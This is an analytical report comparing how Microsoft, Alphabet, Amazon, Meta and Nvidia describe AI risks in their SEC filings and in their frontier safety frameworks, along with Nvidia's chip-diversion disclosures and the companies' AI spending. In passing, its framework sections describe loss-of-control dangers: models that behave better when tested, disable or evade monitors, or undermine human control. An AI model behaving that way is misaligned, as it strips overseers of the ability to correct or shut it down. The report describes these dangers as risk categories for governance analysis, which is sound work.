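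Nvidia then warns that reports of diversion may harm its business and reputation "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". It also warns about "incorrect allegations" that it follows the letter of the rules but not their spirit, or that it exploits loopholes. The risk it describes is mostly that people will say chips are being smuggled. Nvidia acknowledges that a customer or partner might fail to comply and, elsewhere in the risk factor, that it could face penalties for a violation it did not know about. But it never says that smuggling has succeeded, or what a buyer might do with the chips.

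The July 10-Q contains one new sentence on investigations. Nvidia says that "complex U.S. export rules" have led foreign governments to investigate sales of its products, and probably will again. It does not say what the governments suspect. Nvidia evidently reviewed this part of the filing in the summer, since it also corrected its misspelling of Kimi, a Chinese AI model, but it left the paragraph on diversion unchanged.

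The wording became harder to defend in the autumn. On November 8, Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The investigation now also covers possible breaches of export control rules, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026).

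The next day, Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file its 10-Q for the October quarter on time. It said it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of "controlled products" in Taiwan had complied with US rules. This disclosure is much more specific than anything in the risk factor, because Nvidia names a place and says it is checking its own sales. The notice also lists fines or penalties for any export violation as a possible risk, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger behind Second Order by TKN (2026).

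Another reason to read Nvidia's earlier filings with caution is that the company reported material weaknesses in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant accounting error could go undetected. It also withdrew management's conclusions about its disclosure controls in the fiscal 2026 annual report and the April and July 10-Qs, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) explains. Disclosure controls are the procedures that bring important information to the people who write a company's filings. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no misstatement in its past accounts, but it has not said whether they affected its risk factors.

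The SEC is investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to an IANS report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The full scope is unknown, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. If it covers smuggling, the central question would be what Nvidia knew when it described the problem as hypothetical, much as in the Facebook and Alphabet cases. A phrase such as "attempted diversion" would be misleading if managers had good evidence of successful diversion when they signed the 10-Qs, but nothing public so far shows that they did.

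On November 30, Nvidia announced an expanded compliance program covering how customers around the world buy, deploy and gain access to its technology. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a new national security team will assess the risks of the company's products, services and customers. The program is consistent with the statement that Nvidia loses physical control of its chips after a sale, but it suggests that the company could have done more than rely on its customers' compliance programs.

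Its risk factors will probably change as well. *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (footnoted*, 2026) estimates that about a third of the wording in the cautionary statements attached to the company's October-quarter results was new. The additions mention the board's investigation and regulatory inquiries. New language of this kind often moves into the risk factors later. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said in early December that the company needed "to work through a little bit more of our risks" before filing, Inquisitr reported.

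Nvidia had not filed its next 10-Q as of December 5, so the July version remains the latest on file. The paragraph on diversion will be the first to compare when the new filing appears. Nvidia's chief executive has told the Senate that smuggling has happened, which will make it difficult for the company to keep describing diversion as something people attempt and others falsely report.

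## What management's discussion says about AI

In Item 7 of the latest reports, executives present AI as a source of growth and the main reason they are building data centers so quickly. They also describe costs and commitments large enough to hurt the companies if demand falls short.

### Spending and cash

The five companies spent about $414 billion on property and equipment in their latest financial years, nearly three times as much as in 2022. The table shows this spending and free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in billions of dollars.

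| Company (latest year) | Capital spending, 2022 | Capital spending, latest year | Free cash flow, year before | Free cash flow, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (to June 2026) | 23.9 | 115.9 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| Alphabet (2025) | 31.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Amazon (2025) | 58.3 | 128.3 | 38.2 | 11.2 |
| Meta (2025) | 32.0 | 72.2 | 52.1 | 43.6 |
| Nvidia (to January 2026) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 60.7 | 96.6 |

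Nvidia's figure for 2022 covers its fiscal year ending in January 2023. The totals also include assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Amazon had the sharpest fall in free cash flow, even though its operations brought in 20% more cash than the year before. Microsoft's operations brought in 34% more cash, but its capital spending rose by 80%. Nvidia gained because the other four spend much of their data center money on its chips.

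Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2026, and Amazon also expects its spending to rise. Meta (2026) forecast in January that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion this year. In August, *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026) reported that Meta had announced another significant increase in its infrastructure plans.

The effect on profit margins has been small so far. Microsoft's gross margin on cloud services (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing them) fell to 66%, which Microsoft attributes to AI infrastructure and growing use of its AI products. But the company's total operating profit grew faster than its revenue. Alphabet's operating margin stayed at 32%, Meta's fell from 42% to 41%, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saw its operating margin fall from about 37% to 35%.

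Capital spending affects margins slowly because of depreciation. A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, and the charges begin only when the server is ready for use. Microsoft's depreciation rose from $22.0 billion to $34.3 billion in a year, and Alphabet's from $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion. Both companies' depreciation is still far below their annual capital spending, so it will keep rising even if that spending stops growing.

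### Commitments to future spending

The companies have also promised to pay for data centers, chips and computing power that they do not yet have. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft owed $443.5 billion in future lease payments. It had another $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for data centers, and $34.6 billion of construction commitments.

At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started and $237.7 billion of other commitments it could not cancel, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Together, these came to about twice its 2025 revenue. They include cloud capacity that Meta will rent from other companies.

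At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $58.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centers, and $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations. Amazon gives no comparable total in Item 7, but says it can generally cancel its purchase orders in full or in part. The companies define these categories differently, so the totals can't be used to rank them by risk.

A commitment is riskier than a spending plan, which a company can cut when demand weakens. Some of Meta's leases run for as long as 30 years, and no one can forecast demand for AI that far ahead.

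### How long a server lasts

Depreciation depends on a judgment about how long servers will stay useful. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six around the start of the AI boom. Meta raised its estimate to 5.5 years in January 2025. The change cut Meta's depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion and added $1.00 to its earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Also in January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

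Meta's accounts provide the numbers for a worked example. Its servers and network equipment had cost $98.04 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Meta does not report AI servers separately, so this includes its other servers too. Suppose that it spreads the full cost evenly and that the equipment is worth nothing at the end:

- Over 5.5 years, annual depreciation is $98.04 billion ÷ 5.5, or $17.8 billion.
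- Over 4.5 years, it is $98.04 billion ÷ 4.5, or $21.8 billion.
- Taking a year off the assumed life therefore adds about $4.0 billion a year, an increase of 22%.

That is nearly 5% of Meta's operating income for 2025. At the end of 2022, Meta's servers and network equipment had cost only $34.3 billion, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment*. The same one-year cut would have added about $1.4 billion then.

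The real increase would probably be larger at first, because Meta would have to spread each server's remaining cost over fewer years. A server that cost $55,000 and depreciates at $10,000 a year has $35,000 left to depreciate after two years. If its remaining life drops from 3.5 years to 2.5, the annual charge rises to $14,000, an increase of 40%. The same effect appeared in reverse when Meta extended server lives from 5 years to 5.5. The simple method would have predicted a saving of about $1.2 billion, less than half of what Meta reported.

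With a shorter useful life, Meta expenses the same server cost over fewer years. The change may also be a sign that the servers will earn money for less time than Meta expected.

Alphabet lists the useful life of its equipment among its critical accounting estimates, the uncertain judgments that could materially change its results. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of its technical infrastructure, according to edgar.tools. Microsoft and Amazon do not list server lives among their critical estimates. Amazon says writing off another 1% of its inventory would cost $405 million, but it gives no such figure for its servers.

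### Stakes in AI developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all hold stakes in AI companies that also buy computing power from them, directly or through others. If one of those companies failed, its backer could lose both a customer and the value of its investment.

In Item 7, Microsoft describes its partnership with OpenAI under the heading "Industry Trends and Opportunities". The notes to the accounts show that Microsoft held about 25% of OpenAI at the end of June 2026. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI during the year, about 7% of Microsoft's revenue, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at year-end.

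Microsoft's accounting for its stake in OpenAI can mislead a reader who looks only at net income. Each period, Microsoft calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and reports the change as a gain or loss. This produced a loss of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and a gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026.

The gain came mainly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake but increased the assets it could claim. Accountants call this a dilution gain, and it does not mean that OpenAI made a profit. Microsoft reports that its net income rose by 31% with the OpenAI gains and losses and by 22% without them.

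Amazon has a similar interest in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon reported other income of $15.2 billion for 2025, mostly from gains on Anthropic, after a loss of $2.3 billion the year before. It says it is not practicable to estimate how market changes would affect its investments, partly because private companies are hard to value.

In its fiscal 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in infrastructure funds and private companies, including developers of AI models that use its chips. It warns that the startups among these companies may never become profitable. It also says one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, though Nvidia does not name the company.

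### Guarantees and the H20 charge

Nvidia has also guaranteed $3.5 billion of obligations for early-stage companies that are building data centers. The guarantees cover land, power and the "shell", meaning the building without its computers. If one of these companies defaults and the money set aside is not enough, Nvidia may take over the lease and either use the site or sublet it. But a default would be most likely when demand for computing power was weak, which is also when Nvidia would have the most trouble finding a new tenant.

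Alphabet has taken on more of this kind of risk. At the end of 2025, it faced potential costs of up to $22.6 billion from guarantees and credit derivatives, which work like insurance against default. It says in Item 7 that it gave this support to certain "infrastructure related counterparties" and may give more.

Nvidia's Item 7 also contains the clearest example of an AI investment that lost its value. Nvidia has to order parts long before it sells a chip, sometimes more than a year ahead, and it cannot always cancel, so the April 2025 license requirement for the H20 led to a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia later sold only about $60 million of H20 chips under the licenses it received.

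The charge was equal to about 2 percentage points of Nvidia's gross margin for the year, which fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. Nvidia attributes the rest of the fall to selling complete data center systems.

### Safety is missing from the known trends

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia do not name a safety failure, a misuse incident or a delay for safety reasons as a known trend or uncertainty in Item 7. Meta's January 2026 results release does not mention any of these either, though it is weaker evidence because a results release is shorter than Item 7 and follows looser rules.

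The companies discuss delays, but for other reasons. Nvidia says its complex new products have held up production, and that shortages of power or money could delay its customers' data centers. Microsoft uses "responsibly" twice when describing its mission and its partnership with OpenAI, but mentions no related cost or event. None of the four says how much it spends on making AI safe. Alphabet comes closest to giving a separate figure for AI research with its $16.8 billion loss on "Alphabet-level activities", which it says is mainly shared AI research and development.

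The contrast is sharpest in Microsoft's report, where the company admits to AI incidents in Item 1A but reports no financial effect from them in Item 7. The most likely explanation is that the incidents have cost too little to matter to a company with $332 billion of revenue.

Item 303 covers known problems that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. A regulator's order to withdraw a major product might qualify, as might a series of lawsuits that management expected to lose, but a few harmful chatbot answers would not.

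A delay could also meet the test, and high capital spending makes this more likely than it was in 2022. Suppose Microsoft held back a new model for six months after it failed a safety test, leaving a tenth of its equipment idle. At the current rate, depreciation on that equipment would cost about $1.7 billion, or 1% of annual operating income, not counting any lost sales. Microsoft could probably avoid much of the loss by renting the equipment to other customers. If it could not, or if it expected repeated delays, it would find it much harder to leave such delays out of Item 7.

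Management's discussion already covers legal problems that have a known cost. Alphabet names changing regulation as a long-term trend and reports a $3.5 billion European Commission fine among its 2025 costs. Amazon reports a $2.5 billion charge to settle a lawsuit with the Federal Trade Commission. Meta warned in its results release that US trials over "youth-related issues" may lead to a material loss, though it did not connect them with AI.

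An AI safety failure would probably appear in Item 7 in the same way, as a fine, a settlement or lost revenue. Investors who rely on Item 7 would therefore learn about most failures only after the costs were clear.

### From growth to possible write-downs

The financial risk of AI has become more prominent in both the risk factors and management's discussion since 2022. In the risk factors, the companies still warn about flawed algorithms and damaged brands, but Amazon now also warns of write-offs, Microsoft of lower spending by major cloud customers, and Meta that its AI strategy may never succeed.

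The language in Item 7 is milder. Microsoft says its investments "may decrease" its operating margins, and Amazon says its spending can reduce free cash flow in the short term. Alphabet warns that it may earn money from AI differently than from its older products, which could affect growth and margins. None of them forecasts overcapacity, meaning more data centers than customers will pay for.

The companies have some grounds for confidence. Revenue from Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services grew by 41% in fiscal 2026, and the value of commercial contracts that Microsoft had yet to fulfill rose by 84% to $678 billion. But Microsoft will collect the full amount only if its customers can pay, and Nvidia warns that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large data centers.

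The H20 charge came from a government decision, not weak demand for AI, but it shows how quickly chips can lose value when expected buyers disappear. The other four companies now own far more of this equipment than they did in 2022 and have committed to buying or renting much more.

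## Misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm compared across the five companies

All five companies warn investors that AI could cost the company money, lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation, and all mention misuse in some form. Only Microsoft and Meta come close to describing loss of control and catastrophic harm, and they do so in vague or passing phrases.

### The comparison table

A mention is explicit if it names AI and plainly describes the kind of harm in the column. For misuse, it must also cover misuse of the company's own AI. A mention is partial if it meets only part of this definition or depends on how the reader interprets a vague phrase. The years are the labels of the annual reports, except Meta's "2026", which refers to its 10-Q for March 2026. "By" means the wording was in place by then and may be older.

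| Company | Commercial | Legal | Reputational | Misuse | Loss of control | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018, explicit | 2018, explicit | 2018, explicit | By 2025, explicit | By 2025, partial | By 2025, partial |
| Alphabet | 2018, explicit | 2018, explicit | 2018, explicit | By 2025, explicit | Absent | Absent |
| Amazon | By 2023, explicit | By 2023, explicit | By 2023, explicit | 2024 or 2025, partial | Absent | Absent |
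| Meta | By 2023, explicit | By 2023, explicit | By 2023, explicit | 2023, explicit | By 2026, partial | By 2026, partial |
| Nvidia | By 2023, explicit | By 2023, explicit | By 2025, explicit | By 2026, partial | Absent | Absent |

Nvidia's "2026" is less late than it looks, because that report came out within weeks of Alphabet's and Amazon's reports for 2025.

The five companies barely differ in the three columns on business risks. They differ more in the other three, where a word such as "misuse" can mean anything from spam to a weapon.

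### Weak and strong forms of misuse

Spam and impersonation are the mildest form of misuse. Microsoft warns of users using AI to impersonate people, Alphabet warns of problematic content, and Meta warns of deepfakes. These harms can be serious for the victim, but they existed before AI, and companies have long experience handling them.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all warn that attackers may use AI in cyberattacks. Most of these passages describe the company as a victim of attackers who could be using anyone's model. Of the four, only Meta's latest filing lists cyberattacks among the things outsiders might do with the company's own AI. Microsoft's misuse paragraph also listed them until the company cut its examples in 2026.

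Amazon gets only a partial mark because Amazon (2026) mentions AI as a tool for getting around the company's security, but not misuse of the models it builds or rents out. Nvidia also gets a partial mark. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes misuse as a concern that leads governments to restrict sales, but does not say who might misuse AI or what they might do with it.

None of the companies' latest AI warnings mentions chemical, biological or other weapons.

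### Weak and strong forms of loss of control

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all warn that AI can produce inaccurate output, but an ordinary error is not a loss of control.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia also warn of "unintended consequences". The phrase could cover an AI agent that deletes a company's files, but it also covers a hiring tool that turns out to favor men. Because it fits so many ordinary failures, it does not count for even a partial mark.

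Statements about autonomous action come closer to describing loss of control. Microsoft says that human oversight may be necessary for agents that "can take actions autonomously". Meta lists "AI agent" error or malfeasance among the possible causes of a data protection failure. Alphabet's similar sentence about security failures mentions only "employee or insider error or malfeasance" and faults in systems, which suggests that Meta deliberately added agents to a standard phrase. Meta also warns, in a risk factor on software, that agents it uses to develop or maintain its systems may introduce errors.

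None of the five companies warns that an AI system might resist correction, for example by hiding what it is doing or working around an attempt to shut it down. Nvidia comes closest to discussing how AI could be shut down from outside. It describes chips that could be disabled if they detect unauthorized use, and it treats this mechanism as a danger to its business.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Microsoft and Alphabet each come close to describing one of these conditions, but neither combines them. Microsoft comes close to the first when it says that its AI has operated in ways "inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices" and that it expects this to continue, but it might still be able to stop each incident. Alphabet comes close to the second when it says it may not identify or resolve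 all AI failures "before they arise". That is a warning about the limits of testing, since Alphabet might still fix a failure once it appeared.

### Whether harm to society is catastrophic

Microsoft's warning that AI incidents could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society" seems to merit a partial mark, but only barely. Listing society separately from individuals and customers suggests harm on a larger scale than an injury to one user, and the sentence presents AI as the cause. But Microsoft gives no example and doesn't indicate how severe the harm might be, and harm to society can be as minor as the harm from spam.

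Alphabet says that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", without saying whether those effects would be good, bad or mixed. Its next sentence mentions minimizing "unintended harmful effects", so it probably has some bad effects in mind. But it does not say that these would be the broad ones, so it does not get a partial mark.

Meta's phrase "other societal harms" can refer to harm to a single person. In the paragraph on its released models, Meta gives threats to people's safety or well-being as an example of a societal harm.

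Meta earns its partial mark for another passage, a risk factor on the intentional misuse of its services. It again refers to activities that threaten people's safety, but this time it gives examples, including "acts of violence, terrorism" and child exploitation. It then says it may face more risk from "the use of AI technologies in connection with such incidents and activities". None of the other four companies comes as close to connecting AI with an attack that could kill many people. But the list also includes illegal gaming and spam, and Meta doesn't explain what AI would contribute. It could just as easily mean recruitment videos as help with planning an attack.

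Microsoft and Meta also have separate risk factors on catastrophic events, which mention terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks but not AI. Both describe how such an event would affect the company. Microsoft says it might have to delay sales and services, and that a disaster could disrupt the power grids it relies on. Meta says it might face volatile demand for advertising and illness among its staff.

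None of the three companies says that AI could cause or enable a disaster such as the loss of a power grid, so these passages do not count as warnings of catastrophic harm from AI. A reader could still infer that AI might help someone take down a power grid by combining these passages with the warnings about attackers who use AI. Alphabet makes this inference easiest, because it mentions attacks on "telecommunications and other critical infrastructure" in the sentence right after a warning about AI and cyberattacks.

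### Stricter and looser readings

A stricter reader would mark the last two columns "absent" for every company. This reader would count a warning as one of catastrophic harm only if it was that many people could be hurt, and as one of loss of control only if it was that people might be unable to stop the system. Mentions of overseeing agents would not count, because a system that people successfully oversee is under control.

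A less strict reader would count "unintended consequences" as a partial mention of loss of control, which would add Alphabet and Nvidia to Microsoft and Meta. The same reader might count Alphabet's "broad effects on society" as a partial mention of catastrophic harm. This reading has some merit because lawyers choose broad phrases partly to cover events nobody has thought of. If an AI agent caused a disaster, Alphabet's lawyers would probably point to the company's warning about unintended consequences.

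Whether the filings are read strictly or loosely affects the partial marks much more than the overall answer. Even on the looser reading, there is no explicit mention of loss of control or catastrophic harm, and Amazon would still be marked absent on both.

### How often harm to others ends in a loss to the company

Critics often say that risk factors mention harm to other people only as a cause of the company's own losses. The table shows whether this is true of the five companies' AI warnings. It uses Nvidia's paragraph on responsible use from its fiscal 2025 report, Meta's March 2026 10-Q and the other companies' latest annual reports.

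Each sentence counts once, even if it lists several harms. The count excludes risk factors on laws and lawsuits, and those on cyberattacks, where harm to customers is hard to separate from harm to the company. It also excludes sentences that mention only claims, controversy or neutral "effects".

| Company | Sentences that name harm to others | Loss in the same sentence | Loss later in the paragraph | Loss later in the risk factor |
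|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7: fraud and abuse; impersonation; risks to children; harm from products used badly; harmful content; harm to individuals, customers or society; dependence on companions | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Alphabet | 3: discrimination, defamation and similar wrongs; harm to human rights, privacy or employment; misuse and problematic content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4: bias, defamation and similar wrongs; threats to safety and societal harms; misuse of released models; AI used in violence and other abuse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
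| Nvidia | 1: infringement of intellectual property or publicity rights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The criticism holds in all 15 cases. In 13 of them, the company reaches its own loss by the end of the paragraph.

Alphabet and Meta are the two exceptions, and the differences are small. Alphabet ends a paragraph with its warning about AI misuse and doesn't discuss lost users and a damaged reputation until later paragraphs, although the heading already mentions its reputation. Meta lists violence and other abuse in one paragraph and the damage to its business in the next.

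This result is weak evidence of what the companies care about. Item 105 requires companies to disclose what makes investing in them risky, so a harm that never affected shareholders would not belong in Item 1A. A company whose leaders were deeply worried about AI would probably show the same pattern.

The number of harms each company names is more informative. Microsoft names seven in these passages and Amazon names none, under the same rules. Even with its security warnings included, Amazon names harm to others in only two of its 16 AI passages. Item 105 therefore lets a company describe who might get hurt, and Microsoft does so much more than Amazon.

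Splitting the sentences differently would change the totals somewhat. Microsoft also leads Alphabet and Meta partly because it tends to give each hazard its own sentence, while the other two put many hazards into one list.

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Microsoft added the most important new hazards: harmful AI-generated content, harm to society and agents that act on their own.

Meta added most of its hazards in 2023, when it introduced a separate AI risk factor. Its report for 2024 added consumer protection problems as a new hazard. Most of the other additions in that report were specific forms of hazards it had already listed, such as deepfakes (a kind of misinformation) and targeted phishing (a kind of cyberattack).

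Amazon inserted eight mentions of AI. The two on security added hazards, while the other six only gave more detail about familiar business risks.

Alphabet names specific harms, such as defamation and discrimination, that were not in the general sentence about AI it introduced in 2018. Some of these may have been added before 2022.

Nvidia mostly added consequences and detail, as each new export rule gave it more restrictions and losses to describe.

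### What the 2026 filings changed

None of the changes in 2026 added an explicit mention of loss of control or catastrophic harm. Microsoft did add several narrower hazards: harmful dependence on AI companions, risks to children, and attackers gaining access through agents. It also acknowledged that it has experienced incidents with its AI, but this added no hazard or consequence. In its paragraph on misuse, Microsoft removed its examples of hazards and added two consequences.

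By March 2026, Meta had added product liability, younger users and societal harms to its AI risk factor. Some of these may have first appeared in its report for 2025, filed a few months earlier.

Nvidia slightly expanded its warning about smuggling in the spring. In its annual report, it had warned only about reports of diversion and unfair allegations. Three months later, it added that it has no physical control of its products after a sale, and that a compliance failure by a customer or partner could hurt its business. The warning now covers actual failures as well as bad publicity from alleged ones.

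## The filings set beside the companies' own safety frameworks

All five companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous AI capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company is more specific about weapons or cyberattacks in its framework than in its risk factors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies, including all five.

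A reader can check a filing against a framework by comparing what the company wrote about one danger in each document. The framework should be the version in force when the company filed, since a later one may cover dangers that the company had not yet written about anywhere. For example, Alphabet filed its 10-K for 2025 on February 5, 2026. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, dates version 3.0 of its framework to September 2025 and version 3.1 to April 2026, so version 3.0 applies. Readers using version 3.1 should also read Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, in which the company updated its risk factors.

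### What the frameworks cover

The current versions are Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025). Nvidia's nearest equivalent is *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a paper by Simkin, Pope and two other Nvidia staff. "CBRN" in the table stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

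| Company | Dangers covered | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research; loss of control; manipulation | A "high" or "critical" rating means more safeguards before release |
| Alphabet | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned behavior | An "alert threshold" leads to a response plan; release depends on the remaining risk |
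| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including mass fraud; loss of control | A model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe needs safeguards before release |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research | A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards before release |
| Nvidia | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | The top risk class needs a detailed assessment and a committee's approval |

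Microsoft describes its process in the most detail. It first tests its most advanced models on general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well, testers examine it more closely and try to bring out any dangerous abilities, for example by retraining the model or giving it tools. They then rate the danger as low, medium, high or critical.

Microsoft rates a model's weapons risk as medium if the model gives some help to a person with a relevant PhD who wants to develop a known CBRN threat. It rates the risk as high if the model gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education. Microsoft can release a medium-risk model with ordinary safeguards, but it must reduce a high risk to medium before release. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot do so.

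Google leaves itself more room for judgment. It may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own adds little risk. That makes sense for a single release, because an attacker would use the other model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk on the latest version, welcomes the new, lower warning levels but finds that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

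The other frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would earn only about half of the available points, which is roughly three times the median score.

### How the frameworks treat loss of control

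Three of the companies' frameworks treat loss of control as a separate danger, which none of the five companies does in its risk factors. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The company added this danger in a February 2026 update, which followed new rules in the European Union, New York and California. But it has not yet set a threshold for loss of control, so no test result for that danger can trigger the framework's safeguards.

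Google has a threshold for a model that understands its situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches the threshold, Google periodically reviews the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

Meta looks at how people might lose control of a model. They might become unable to judge its safety before release, perhaps because it detects tests and behaves better during them. They might also become unable to monitor it in use, because it disables its monitors or learns to avoid them. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

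Amazon has no threshold for loss of control in its safety framework. It has one for a model that could fully automate AI research, but the danger it describes is that such a model would speed up the development of other models that help people make weapons or attack computers.

Nvidia's paper doesn't list loss of control either, although it automatically puts a model that acts without a user's approval in the top risk class. Simkin and colleagues say Nvidia is not developing any frontier models, but they define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, which would exclude nearly every model ever released.

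Nvidia's framework also gives a formula for scoring hazards, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, each rated up to 4, for a maximum of 64. In its example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 afterward. No combination of the allowed ratings produces 49, so the example is poor evidence that Nvidia's engineers use the formula as written.

The frameworks also leave out many of the models the companies sell. Amazon's covers models that Amazon developed, which excludes the Claude models it offers through AWS. Microsoft's covers its own models and other companies' models that it has substantially retrained. An OpenAI model that Microsoft resells without much retraining seems to fall outside Microsoft's framework, though OpenAI has its own.

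### The same danger in two documents

The table pairs each framework with a filing from about the same time. For Meta, it uses the 10-Q for the quarter to March 2026 because that filing reprints the risk factors and is closer in date to the framework than the last 10-K is. Amazon's framework is a year older than its 10-K for 2025, but Amazon was still using it to assess new models.

| Company | Danger | In the framework | In the filing | Missing from the filing |
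|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons | Four levels of help that a model might give a weapon maker | Malicious actors may misuse its AI for "unlawful purposes" (10-K for fiscal 2026) | Any mention of weapons |
| Alphabet | Loss of control | A model that can undermine human control | Testing may miss some AI failures (10-K for 2025) | A model that works against its overseers |
| Meta | Loss of control | AI that disables or evades its monitors | Superintelligence may lead to bias, defamation and similar problems (10-Q) | Any failure of monitoring or control |
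| Amazon | Cyberattacks | An Amazon model helps a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new flaws | Someone may use AI to get around Amazon's security (10-K for 2025) | Amazon's own model as the attacker's tool |
| Nvidia | CBRN weapons | AI enables the use of weapons of mass destruction | Concern about misuse leads governments to restrict sales (10-K for fiscal 2026) | What the misuse might be |

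The contrast between framework and filing is most striking at Meta. Meta published its framework about three weeks before it filed the 10-Q, and both documents use the word "superintelligence". The framework opens with Meta's plan to bring personal superintelligence to everyone and later describes AI that deceives its monitors. The 10-Q lists only the familiar legal and reputational problems.

Alphabet's omission is easier to overlook because its warning about testing is candid. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force at the time, already covered the risk that a model might undermine human control. An investor who reads that Alphabet may not catch all AI failures "before they arise" would probably think of a chatbot that gives wrong answers, not one that hides what it is doing.

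Amazon describes itself as a possible source of cyberattackers' tools in its safety framework, but only as a victim of cyberattacks in its 10-K.

Copyright claims, defamation, energy use and users' dependence on AI companions appear in the filings but not in the frameworks' lists of severe dangers. Microsoft handles discrimination and other harms that depend on local law and culture through a separate program. Meta limits its framework to catastrophes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI. A slow decline in teenagers' mental health would probably not qualify, even if it affected millions.

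The frameworks also contain almost nothing about money. Google mentions the harm to innovation when it explains why it doesn't recommend tighter security for some models, but none of the companies estimates what a delayed or canceled release would cost.

### What executives have said

Some of the companies' leaders have talked about extreme risks more bluntly than the companies do in their filings or safety frameworks. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

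Mark Zuckerberg was more restrained in *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter. Most of it is about what people could do with the technology, but he also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced his own superintelligence team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He asked how people could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, and argued for building more limited systems that stay under human control. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly criticized predictions of disaster, so his public remarks are at least consistent with Nvidia's filings.

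In September 2026, Hassabis backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in AI development, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This matters to investors because a slowdown could delay the products that are supposed to pay for Alphabet's data centers. Alphabet had filed its 10-K seven months earlier, so it could not have mentioned Hassabis's position, but it will have to decide whether to discuss a possible slowdown in the next one.

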